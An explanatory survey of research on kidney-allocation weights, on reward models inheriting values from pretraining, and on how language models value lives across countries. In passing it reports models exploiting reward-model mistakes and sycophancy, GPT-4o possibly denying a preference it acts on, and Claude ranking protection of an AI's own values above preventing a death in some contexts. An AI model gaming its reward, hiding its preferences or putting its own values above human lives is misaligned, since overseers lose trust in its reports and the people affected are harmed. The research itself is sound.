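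Half of the participants used thresholds or something similar. One person refused to distinguish between a patient with one child and a patient with two, because losing a parent is terrible in both cases. An additive model would give the second patient twice the bonus. Some counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, when they thought staying on dialysis became seriously dangerous. Others cared about dependants only if they were young. Freedman and colleagues avoided an additive model by giving each of their eight profiles its own weight, but this works only for small surveys. The five features in Boerstler and colleagues' second study already allow more than 2,000 profiles.

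Four people changed their minds while talking. One first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. It is hard to say whether a system should learn the first opinion or the second, though most people would probably want others to act on their considered view.

When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of how people decide, many said that weighing and adding up features came closest to what they were trying to do. They could say which features mattered more, but not by how much. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. The same researchers also appear on several of these papers, so the evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests. Still, the interviews fit the survey results. A simple model may predict most choices well but misrepresent the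 reasons behind them, so its predictions could fail for a new kind of patient.

The two reasons for counting Tom's drinking also came up separately in the interviews. Some participants looked forward and asked whether a patient had the problem under control. Others looked back, and one said that past behaviour should "absolutely matter" if the patient had known the danger. A third group thought drinking shouldn't count at all.

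### Language models as judges

A hospital could ask a language model instead of surveying people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how the models' answers would differ from people's, using 14 choices from the earlier human research. Nine varied only a patient's age, drinking or number of dependants, and five involved trade-offs. The researchers asked each model the 14 questions 60 times. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer current.

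People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, while the models did so in 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of theirs. But this compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of many different people, and one person answering an easy question 60 times would also be very consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use the model this way, asking one system repeatedly. That is a fair reply, because if every hospital consulted the same model, a patient whom one committee might have favoured would lose at all of them.

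The models mostly agreed with people about age and drinking when nothing else differed. Most people favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer, and some other models counted dependants only when the patients were otherwise the same. In a repeat of the eight-profile survey, people generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many models gave drinking more weight. Llama 3.3 70B always chose the light drinker, whatever the patients' ages and health, a rule that could help a 70-year-old but not Tom.

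Offering the models a coin flip changed little. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. The models also did not often choose the option when it was reworded as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of people's forced choices to 77%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data got 78%, so the language model's general knowledge seems to have added nothing. The fine-tuned models also learned to flip coins roughly as often as people did, but often in the wrong cases. Over 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

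A second study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), found almost the reverse. It used newer models and asked about blame openly. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while patient B drank heavily, smoked or took drugs and has since stopped. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared the answers with those people gave in an earlier study.

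People and models agreed that patients are responsible for their harmful behaviour, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to patient A, while nearly all the models preferred to decide at random. Models using extended reasoning chose patient A only 9.4% of the time. On a seven-point scale of agreement that it would be unfair to decide by B's behaviour, the models averaged 5.6 and people averaged 3.9.

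What patient B had known also affected the models' choices much more than people's views, which hardly changed. Without extended reasoning, the models chose patient A 37% of the time if B had known the risks, and 13% if B had neither known them nor had easy access to the information. A doctor who explains risks to patients for a living might, like the models, give more weight to what B had known.

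Hosseini and colleagues point to their study's set-up to explain why the models were willing to randomise. The wording does not explain it, because they got the same result when they called the option a coin flip. Their two patients are otherwise identical, and the story rules out any medical difference due to the behaviour. In the earlier study, a model could treat heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant would go worse. If that is why the models favoured light drinkers there, their choices were based on risk rather than blame, but nobody has tested this directly.

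The models explain their choices by appeal to equal treatment, and Hosseini and colleagues argue from this that the models hold a stable commitment to fair procedure. Training could have produced both the choices and the explanations, so the explanations don't show where the commitment came from. Tom might prefer to have such a model decide instead of the public, but survey participants who disagreed with the model would be right to ask who had decided that its standard of fairness should replace theirs.

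### How the official weights come about

Most transplanted kidneys in the United States come from people who have died, and the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for allocating those kidneys. Its current rules sort patients into ranked categories, and nobody in a lower category can pass anyone in a higher one. The OPTN has been working on a replacement called continuous distribution, which would add up weighted points for each patient.

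*Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2022) describes an online exercise in paired comparisons that ran from January to March 2022. Participants compared, for example, a medically urgent patient with one who is biologically very hard to match, and rated the difference in importance from 1 to 9. The kidney exercise drew 431 responses. Transplant hospital staff were the largest group, followed by other professionals and then patients, and the general public was among the smallest. Medical urgency ranked as the most important factor, and living near the donor's hospital ranked as the least important.

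These answers informed the weights but did not determine them. Larkin and White stress that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey" and that a committee would weigh it alongside comments and legal requirements. The committee then worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* reports that a new algorithm cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds, so the team could try thousands of policies. The committee named the results it wanted, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list, smaller racial gaps and no fewer transplants for children, and a computer searched for weights that would produce them.

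The OPTN's committee started from the consequences, reversing the method of Freedman and colleagues, who inferred weights from choices and then looked at the consequences. The committee's approach is probably a better way to write a policy, because few people can tell what a weight of 0.1 will do to a waiting list. But a participant can no longer trace a survey answer to a number in the formula.

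Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, sets out the ten attributes the committee chose and four candidate sets of weights. All four give a weight of 0.400 to patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. Medical urgency gets 0.096, even though the 2022 exercise ranked it first. The two results differ less than they appear to, because an urgent patient gets all the urgency points at once, while the antibody points rise steeply and reach the maximum only for the patients who are hardest to match.

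None of the ten attributes concerns drinking, smoking, weight, dependants or criminal record, but one rewards past conduct. Having donated an organ carries a weight of 0.096, the same as medical urgency. The OPTN's ethics and living donor committees see ethical and legal grounds for this priority. Someone might think donors deserve it, or that it encourages others to donate, so this weight can also reflect more than one reason.

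The plan has stalled. In September 2023 the OPTN's board told the committee to also work on reducing the number of donated kidneys that go unused, and by July 2025 a committee summary from the OPTN (2025) listed the project as "paused". Lung allocation is further along. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* reports that a points system for lungs was approved for clinical use in March 2023, and board minutes from the OPTN (2026) record an emergency change to the lung policy. Meanwhile, AI research on real kidney offers has turned to predicting whether they will be accepted. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses OPTN records to predict whether anyone among the first 100 places on a kidney's offer list will accept it, which could help reduce waste but doesn't address how patients should be ordered.

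### Should lifestyle count?

The forward-looking case for considering lifestyle is that a kidney does more good in someone who will look after it. Doctors can test this by checking whether people who used to drink heavily keep their new kidneys as long as other patients. If they do, the argument fails for them. If they don't, a forecast of how long the transplant will last can take past drinking into account, and giving it any further weight penalizes patients for having drunk.

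Some people think a penalty is fair. Only one of the two patients can have the kidney, and it may seem wrong for Nadia to go without it because of a need that Tom helped to create. This argument is stronger here than in sentencing, where a court can be lenient to one defendant without taking anything from another. It also has wide support, judging by the two-thirds of people who chose patient A.

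But "five drinks a day" leaves out most of what determines whether Tom is to blame. He may have been addicted since his teens, or may never have heard that alcohol could harm his kidneys. Several of Keswani and colleagues' participants worried about penalising people for things beyond their control, such as obesity due to genes or poverty. Tom could also die because of the penalty, which few people would think he deserves for drinking. And if patients knew that an honest answer about alcohol could move them down the list, some would lie to their doctors.

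These objections are good reasons to keep past drinking out of a formula, as the OPTN's plan does. They are weaker against a doctor who knows Tom well and judges that he is likely to relapse, because that judgment is about his future and Tom can answer it with evidence.

### Whom to ask

Clinicians are the right people to ask about medical facts. Participants in Freedman and colleagues' study cut a 30-year-old patient's weight from 1 to 0.236 if the patient had skin cancer in remission. They weren't told how that history affects survival, so some may have overestimated the danger. Freedman and colleagues point out that medical training is much less help in deciding whether a parent should come before someone without children. Kidney doctors seem to agree. In earlier interviews cited by Keswani and colleagues, the doctors focused on patients' health and preferred to leave social factors to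 policymakers.

The public has a claim to be heard because it supplies the organs and anyone may need one. People can also judge without knowing which rule would favour them. But they answer quickly, often about an illness they have never seen. Freedman and colleagues also warn that their online participants may not represent the population. Giving people information and time to discuss the cases would help, since some of those interviewed changed their views just by explaining them.

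Patients know what dialysis is like and have the most to lose. Each also has an interest in particular weights: someone who has waited nine years would gain from a high weight on waiting time. Transplant hospitals have interests too, so this is a reason to ask many kinds of patient rather than to exclude patients. In the OPTN's exercise, most of those who took part as patients were transplant recipients or their relatives, so people still waiting for a kidney were a minority of the group meant to represent them.

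## Reward models and the values inherited from pretraining

AI companies choose the raters who compare a language model's answers, but those comparisons only adjust a model that has already been pretrained on huge amounts of text. Pretraining makes some answers likely and others unlikely before the raters see any.

### Why the starting model acts as a prior

Because RLHF pushes a chatbot towards high-scoring answers, the chatbot could end up producing odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training looks for the chatbot with the highest value of

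average reward − (1/η) · KL(π, π_base)

π is the chatbot's probability for each answer, and π_base is the starting model's. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are and is zero only when they are identical. A larger η weakens the penalty, so the reward counts for more.

This problem has an exact solution. For a request x and an answer y with reward r(x, y), the best chatbot has

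π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(η·r(x, y))

with the products rescaled to add up to 1. The proof is short. Rearranging the terms turns the first expression into a constant minus 1/η times the KL divergence between π and this solution, which is highest when the two are the same.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the solution as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. The hypotheses are answers rather than reward functions, but the prior affects the result in the same way. If the starting model gives one answer a thousandth of the probability of another, the first answer's reward must be 6.9/η higher for the two to become equally likely.

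Suppose a developer trains two chatbots from different starting models, using the same reward model and η = 1 for both. Each chatbot must answer the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with "love", "freedom" or "money".

| Answer | Reward | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 1.5 | 70% | 83% | 20% | 31% |
| Freedom | 1 | 20% | 14% | 70% | 66% |
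| Money | 0 | 10% | 3% | 10% | 3% |

Chatbot B still says "freedom" about two times in three, even though "love" has the higher reward. Raising η above about 2.5 would make "love" its most likely answer. But a higher η also lets the chatbot exploit mistakes in the reward model more, which limits how far developers can raise it.

Real training only approximates the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the match with Bayes' rule holds as training converges, and that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Stopping early also keeps a chatbot close to the starting model, so that model matters either way.

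### The prior enters twice

Developers also build the reward model from a language model, which has tendencies of its own, so the reward may not be the neutral measure of what raters want that the example assumed. Suppose they build it on starting model B, and this leads it to give "freedom" a reward of 1.5 and "love" a reward of 1, although the raters' comparisons have not changed. Chatbot B now produces "freedom" 83% of the time instead of 66%. Weakening the penalty would make this worse, because the skewed reward would count for more.

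In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Brian Christian and colleagues tested whether real reward models differ in this way. They chose ten leading reward models that anyone can download, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. Each model scored words from lists compiled by psychologists as answers to 54 versions of the question above, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. One list covers words about agency, or individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion, or relationships (love, family, friendship).

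The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to the question about the best thing than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or about two-fifths of the typical spread in the rankings, which the researchers call a medium effect.

The reversal matters because a reward model might score some words highly whatever the question. That may have happened with a second list, of moral words. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher both as the best thing and as the worst, which is hard to read as a preference for authority.

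The contrast is also only relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words among the top answers for both families. When the researchers searched the whole vocabulary that the two families share, the ten highest-scoring answers from Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

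Size could explain part of the gap, since three of the four Gemma-based reward models have 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The researchers' other tests make that explanation less likely.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues next examined Gemma and Llama themselves, without a reward model. They compared the probabilities that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama gave to 82 agency and communion nouns, and found the same split both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in those with only pretraining.

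They then ran the fine-tuning formula backwards. Given a model's probabilities before and after training, it is possible to solve for the reward that would have produced the change:

r(x, y) = (1/η) · log(π_after(y|x) / π_before(y|x)) + a constant

The formula gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, even though Llama wasn't made that way. The analysis gave little weight to words that neither model would produce. Among about 85,000 entries, "Freedom" then scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated this for 21 pairings of Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size.

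To check that the method detects real changes, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with words such as "obedience" and "tradition". The method recovered all ten words they had used.

### Training on the same comparisons

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started one from Llama and one from Gemma, using the same settings and the same 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset. The gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the score for "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model and the score for "families" rose in the Llama-based one, but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

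Training on more data reduced the difference between the two families, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons in runs that used between 13,000 and 106,000 from another dataset. Even that may not be enough for other models or methods. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based model persisted at the largest amount of data. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that team used a training method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its values, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

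Few people ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing in the world in one word. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers, but in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether such results extend to realistic requests. The training runs also used small models, mostly from two families released in 2024. The study did not test whether a chatbot trained with a Llama-based reward model would give different advice to someone choosing, for example, between a job abroad and staying near a sick parent.

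### Why comparisons can leave a value untouched

The gap probably stopped narrowing because few of the comparisons were relevant to it. If two answers to a coding question differ in accuracy but not in the weight they give to independence, the rater's choice doesn't show how much the rater values independence. The starting model's tendency then persists, just as a prior does when the data are uninformative.

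*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in chatbots. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tracked the stances in the models' answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on a standard set of comparisons usually changed these stances only a little, because the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. The same kind of training could change stances much more when the researchers designed the chosen and rejected answers to express different values.

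The stage before that, in which a model imitates examples of good answers, had a large and early effect. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised a small Llama model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 15 points.

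Whoever supplies the example answers can therefore override some of the values a model gets from pretraining. Those answers may themselves pass on another model's values. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that wrote answers in the WildChat conversations.

Imitation and comparison also differ in how well they remove an existing leaning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They trained 11 versions of a Llama model, ranging from one that always sided with the Republican majority to one that sided with the Democratic majority 99% of the time. They then trained each version again on data that represented the two parties equally. Imitation made all of them side with each party about equally often. Direct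 preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, changed their leanings little.

The fine-tuning formula behind DPO explains the result. If half of the comparisons favour each answer, the two answers have equal rewards, and equal rewards leave the starting probabilities unchanged. Imitation instead moves a model towards the frequencies in the data, whatever its starting probabilities. To remove an inherited leaning with DPO, a developer therefore has to know about it first and then use data that lean the other way. Liu and colleagues also found that smaller models acquired such leanings when they learned from a larger model's output, even when that output contained no explicit opinion questions.

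The starting model had a lasting effect on politeness as well. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models scenes such as one where someone who baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The expert thinks it deserves one star and can say "terrible", "not amazing" or something kinder. The researchers used the models' choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind.

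Researchers trained a Qwen and a Llama model on two feedback datasets with two methods, for a total of eight runs. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The feedback changed both models, but Qwen continued to put more weight on information than Llama did with either dataset. The models' makers had already trained them to follow instructions, so some of this difference may come from that training and not from pretraining.

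### Describing the comparisons in words

If leanings are hard to remove without knowing what they are, a readable account of what the training data reward would help. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a set of comparisons into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues go further by separating a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired answers differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which answer people chose.

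The method represents each answer in a pair as a list of numbers, subtracts one list from the other, and breaks the difference into 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant. Across seven datasets, these features captured on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing.

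The preference datasets contain conflicting judgments. On LMArena, where people vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. But in a dataset from Anthropic, raters tended to prefer refusals of violent or illegal requests. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that LMArena's voters, unlike raters in two other datasets, did not seem to favour polite answers. Developers often mix such datasets, so a single reward model learns from raters who disagree.

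Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where people had voted against a refusal. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, and its other abilities did not suffer. Random guessing would score 25%. Most people would probably welcome the change, but the researchers made it by replacing the voters' judgment with their own. Their paper does show which judgments they replaced.

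A description of which answers win can still mislead. In one dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what people had asked. The raters may have had nothing against sustainability, but a reward model could learn to penalise it everywhere, including in answers to questions about the environment.

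### Looking at the reward model itself

Finding out what a reward model brings from pretraining requires testing the model as well as describing the comparisons it was trained on. The Llama- and Gemma-based models in the Skywork runs learned from identical data, so describing that data can't show any differences they inherited from pretraining.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label answers for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, and estimated how each feature affected a reward model's scores. Before the reward model was trained on 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harm, it scored harmless answers 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, other things being equal. After training, it scored them 2.09 points higher, so the training had much of its intended effect.

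Even so, the trained model gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected in 26% of pairs. In the pairs it got wrong both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time. The scores alone don't show whether the raters made mistakes in those pairs or the two models share assumptions that the raters don't.

Researchers have also tested reward models for particular faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. A simple change to the models' internal representations reduced some biases, but others persisted. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models poorly match the opinions of several demographic groups, and that prompting them to adopt a group's perspective was not enough to fix this.

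*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of why one answer outscored another and filters them with counterfactual tests of whether the score would change if the answer did. These tests provide better evidence about causes than a correlation does. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six likely ways to get an undeserved high score, including polished or prestigious language. Further training against these patterns made three reward models more resistant to them.

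### Descriptions that people can correct

Raters could also check the description themselves. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) note that two options usually differ in many ways, and that a standard Bradley-Terry model treats every difference as an equally plausible reason for a choice. They have a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option, condense these into ten dimensions, and learn a person's preferences along only those dimensions. For films, the dimensions include humour and emotional depth. After each choice, the person can see what the model has inferred and correct it.

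In experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Using these dimensions instead of the same number of random ones improved predictions of new choices by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films. Letting people confirm or remove each inference added another 4.5 points for the dilemmas. It added nothing for films, but people still preferred the summaries that included their corrections. A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that a description is accurate, though it may matter for other reasons, such as giving them a say in what a system assumes about them.

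The approach also relies on a language model to determine what counts as a reason. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may inherit that model's biases. The same risk applies to most of these tools, including the method in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), which extracts features from inside a reward model and uses GPT-4o to name them. A label such as "ethical considerations" doesn't specify whose ethics the feature tracks.

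Without collecting new labels, developers could also build reward models on two different base models, train both on the same comparisons, and find the requests on which they disagree. Raters could then judge those cases, which the comparisons evidently did not settle. But this check would miss any value that both models inherited and no rater endorsed, such as a tendency to value lives in some countries more than lives in others. Base models could share such values because they learn from much of the same internet text.

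## How language models weigh lives in different countries

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o, a chatbot model OpenAI released in 2024, valued lives in some countries far above lives in others. They estimated that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They inferred this figure from a curve fitted to thousands of simpler choices, without asking the model about that trade directly, so its meaning depends on how they fitted the curve.

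### From choices to exchange rates

In each question, the researchers described two outcomes as "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state the model would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". The main set of 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

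They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, which represents how much the model's answers vary:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. For exchange rates, the outcomes were quantities of something, such as a number of lives in one country, and the researchers drew a logarithmic curve through the utilities for each country:

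U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

An exchange rate is the ratio between two quantities that have the same utility on their respective curves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's utility for saving N people is 0.5·ln(N) + 1.0 in country A and 0.5·ln(N) + 0.2 in country B. Saving ten people in A then has a utility of about 2.15. Reaching that utility in B takes about 50 people, so the exchange rate is about five lives in B for one in A.

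Five to one sounds extreme, but the choices behind it could be fairly mild. If σ² is 0.5 for each outcome, this model would save ten people in A over ten in B only 79% of the time. The logarithm does the rest. Doubling the number of people saved adds just 0.35 to the utility, so B needs more than two doublings to make up a gap of 0.8. When both curves have the same slope, the exchange rate is

exp((b_A − b_B) / a)

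and halving the slope to 0.25 would raise it from 5 to about 25, with the same gap between the countries. A huge exchange rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that it hardly responds to the number of people saved. If the slopes differ, there isn't a single rate at all. With a slope of 0.6 for B, 26 people in B would match ten in A, but 1,200 would match 1,000.

### What GPT-4o's choices implied

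Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. They add that the model might deny this preference if asked outright. GPT-4o would also have traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

Need may explain part of the order, since people in poorer countries have less access to treatment, but it can't explain all of it, because Japan is rich and came far above the United States. Larger models' utilities were also more similar to one another, which the researchers attribute to overlapping pretraining data. This would fit the evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models, though it doesn't explain this particular order. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI chose the order.

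The models' choices were much more orderly than random answers would be, which supports taking the result seriously. In the largest of the 23 models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. GPT-4o's utilities for outcomes stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the question after pages of software code. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict utilities from the models' internal activity.

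Coherent answers don't establish that a model understood the question as the researchers did. The prompt asks about what an observation implies about the world. News that ten people in Pakistan have recovered from a terminal illness might suggest that Pakistani hospitals have improved, and someone who values every life equally could welcome it more than the same news from the United States. In one rerun that reworded the question to address this ambiguity, GPT-4o's preferences between countries became much weaker.

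### Letting the model answer "no preference"

Another objection is that a model forced to pick "A" or "B" cannot indicate that lives are equal. Mazeika and colleagues partly answered this by presenting choices in both orders. GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000, and $10,000 over a car, whichever option came first. Between $3,000 and a car, it chose whichever was labelled "A". Always picking "A" therefore seems to indicate indifference, and averaging over the two orders correctly records it as 50–50. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between countries in this sense, the method would have shown it.

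Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested the objection in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the 11 countries from the original analysis. They averaged its ratings instead of fitting curves, so the test did not exactly repeat the exchange-rate calculation. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with that option in the middle.

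These results are compatible. Like the people in the kidney surveys who seemed to lean towards one patient but preferred to flip a coin, GPT-4o may have a leaning that it doesn't act on when it can answer that lives are equal. Which result matters depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a Pakistani life is worth more than an American one will probably be told that they are equal. An aid charity that has a model rank 500 grant applications might get a ranking that reflects the leaning, unless it tells the model to give tied applications the same rank.

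Khan and colleagues also found that small format changes affect measurements of models' cultural values more generally. They gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Prompting a model to answer as someone from a given country didn't reliably help. Even with optimised prompts, the models' answers differed from people's by almost twice as much, on average, as different countries' answers differed from each other. A company that tests its model with one format could easily conclude that the model leans towards a culture when another format would show something else. The researchers don't think this makes such tests worthless, but they recommend that evaluators commit to a method before seeing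 the results.

### The same choice in a news article and a Reddit post

In ordinary use, a model usually faces such choices in the middle of some other task, which is a bigger change than reversed answers or typing errors. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues varied the task. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog, and also with no task. The 50 outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions, gaining or owing money, saving animals and stopping an AI system's shutdown. Each model compared every pair 20 times in each of the five contexts, for a total of 122,500 comparisons per model. Unlike in the original study, the models could reason before they answered.

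The broad order of outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two, so a model that ranked preventing nuclear war above receiving $100 in the school essay context did so in the Reddit context too. This consistency supports the original claim of coherence. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the outcomes about human life were among the least stable.

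Exchange rates moved more. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio between their utilities across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, so a model that treated one outcome as twice as good as another in one context might treat it as nearly five times as good in a different context. This figure somewhat overstates the instability, because the gap between the highest and lowest of five estimates includes chance variation. The average shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. These figures are ratios of utilities, so they don't measure how many lives a model would trade for one. Because the utility curve is logarithmic, a modest shift in utility could change that number far more.

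In a related experiment, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such shifts were just noise. Models ranked 15 countries on traits such as how democratic they are and how cool their people are. For one Llama model, changing the context produced a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the amount of randomness in the model's answers. Every model leaned more towards countries in the Global North when given no task than on average across the contexts. Most earlier studies asked questions without a task, so they may have measured one end of a range.

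The experiment doesn't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. Someone who argues that models have stable values could point out that a person who ghostwrites a Reddit post also writes things they don't believe. That is a good reason not to say that the model's "true" values changed. But an article that treats someone's life as less important does them the same harm either way.

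### Newer models

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is now several generations old. The most capable model that Trhlik and colleagues tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its ranking of outcomes about human life hardly changed with the context. The correlation between the two contexts that differed most was 0.96, compared with 0.42 for a Qwen model. This may be partly because Claude always ranked preventing a death above adding a year of life. But its ranking of lives against other things did change. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing one death below preventing changes to an AI's own values for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing for the video blog, and for none in the other three contexts.

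The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies the approach of *Utility Engineering* to models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Models choose which country's growing influence they would welcome more and which country they trust more to be a force for good. Their answers don't test the finding about GPT-4o, because someone can distrust a government and still think its citizens' lives matter as much as anyone's. The dashboard switches off extended reasoning and presents each question once in each order of the options. It also excludes refusals, so if a model often refuses to rank countries, its ranking reflects only the questions it answered.

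### The price of an hour

Many people may let a chatbot rearrange their appointments, though few will ever ask one to choose between lives. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (October 2026), He, Goethals and colleagues asked five models whether a user should accept money for a one-hour delay. The only detail they changed about the user was their country, which covered all 193 UN member states. For each country, they raised the offer from $1 to $25 in 50-cent steps. The table shows the average offer at which each model switched from no to yes, across three wordings of the question.

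| Model | Africa | South America | Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $16.80 | $16.10 | $20.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $3.00 | $3.70 | $6.60 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $1.60 | $2.70 | $6.30 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $6.50 | $5.50 | $8.80 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $15.40 | $16.20 | $18.50 |

All five models put the highest price on an hour in Europe, and four put the lowest on an hour in Africa. The choice of model often mattered more than the country. For example, Mistral's price for Africa was more than twice DeepSeek's for Europe. The wording of the question also mattered. With one version, Mistral gave the same price, $25, for every country, which was the highest the experiment allowed.

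Average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries in the DeepSeek and GLM prices, but only about 24% in Mistral's. Economists often value time by what someone could have earned in it, and DeepSeek and GLM may have learned this idea in training. The idea has some merit. If Amina earns $2 an hour and Lukas earns $20, an offer of $4 to wait is two hours' pay for Amina and 12 minutes' pay for Lukas. Amina might be glad to accept and annoyed with an assistant that refused on her behalf. Her time then has a lower price in dollars because each dollar is worth more to her, which doesn't imply that her hour matters less.

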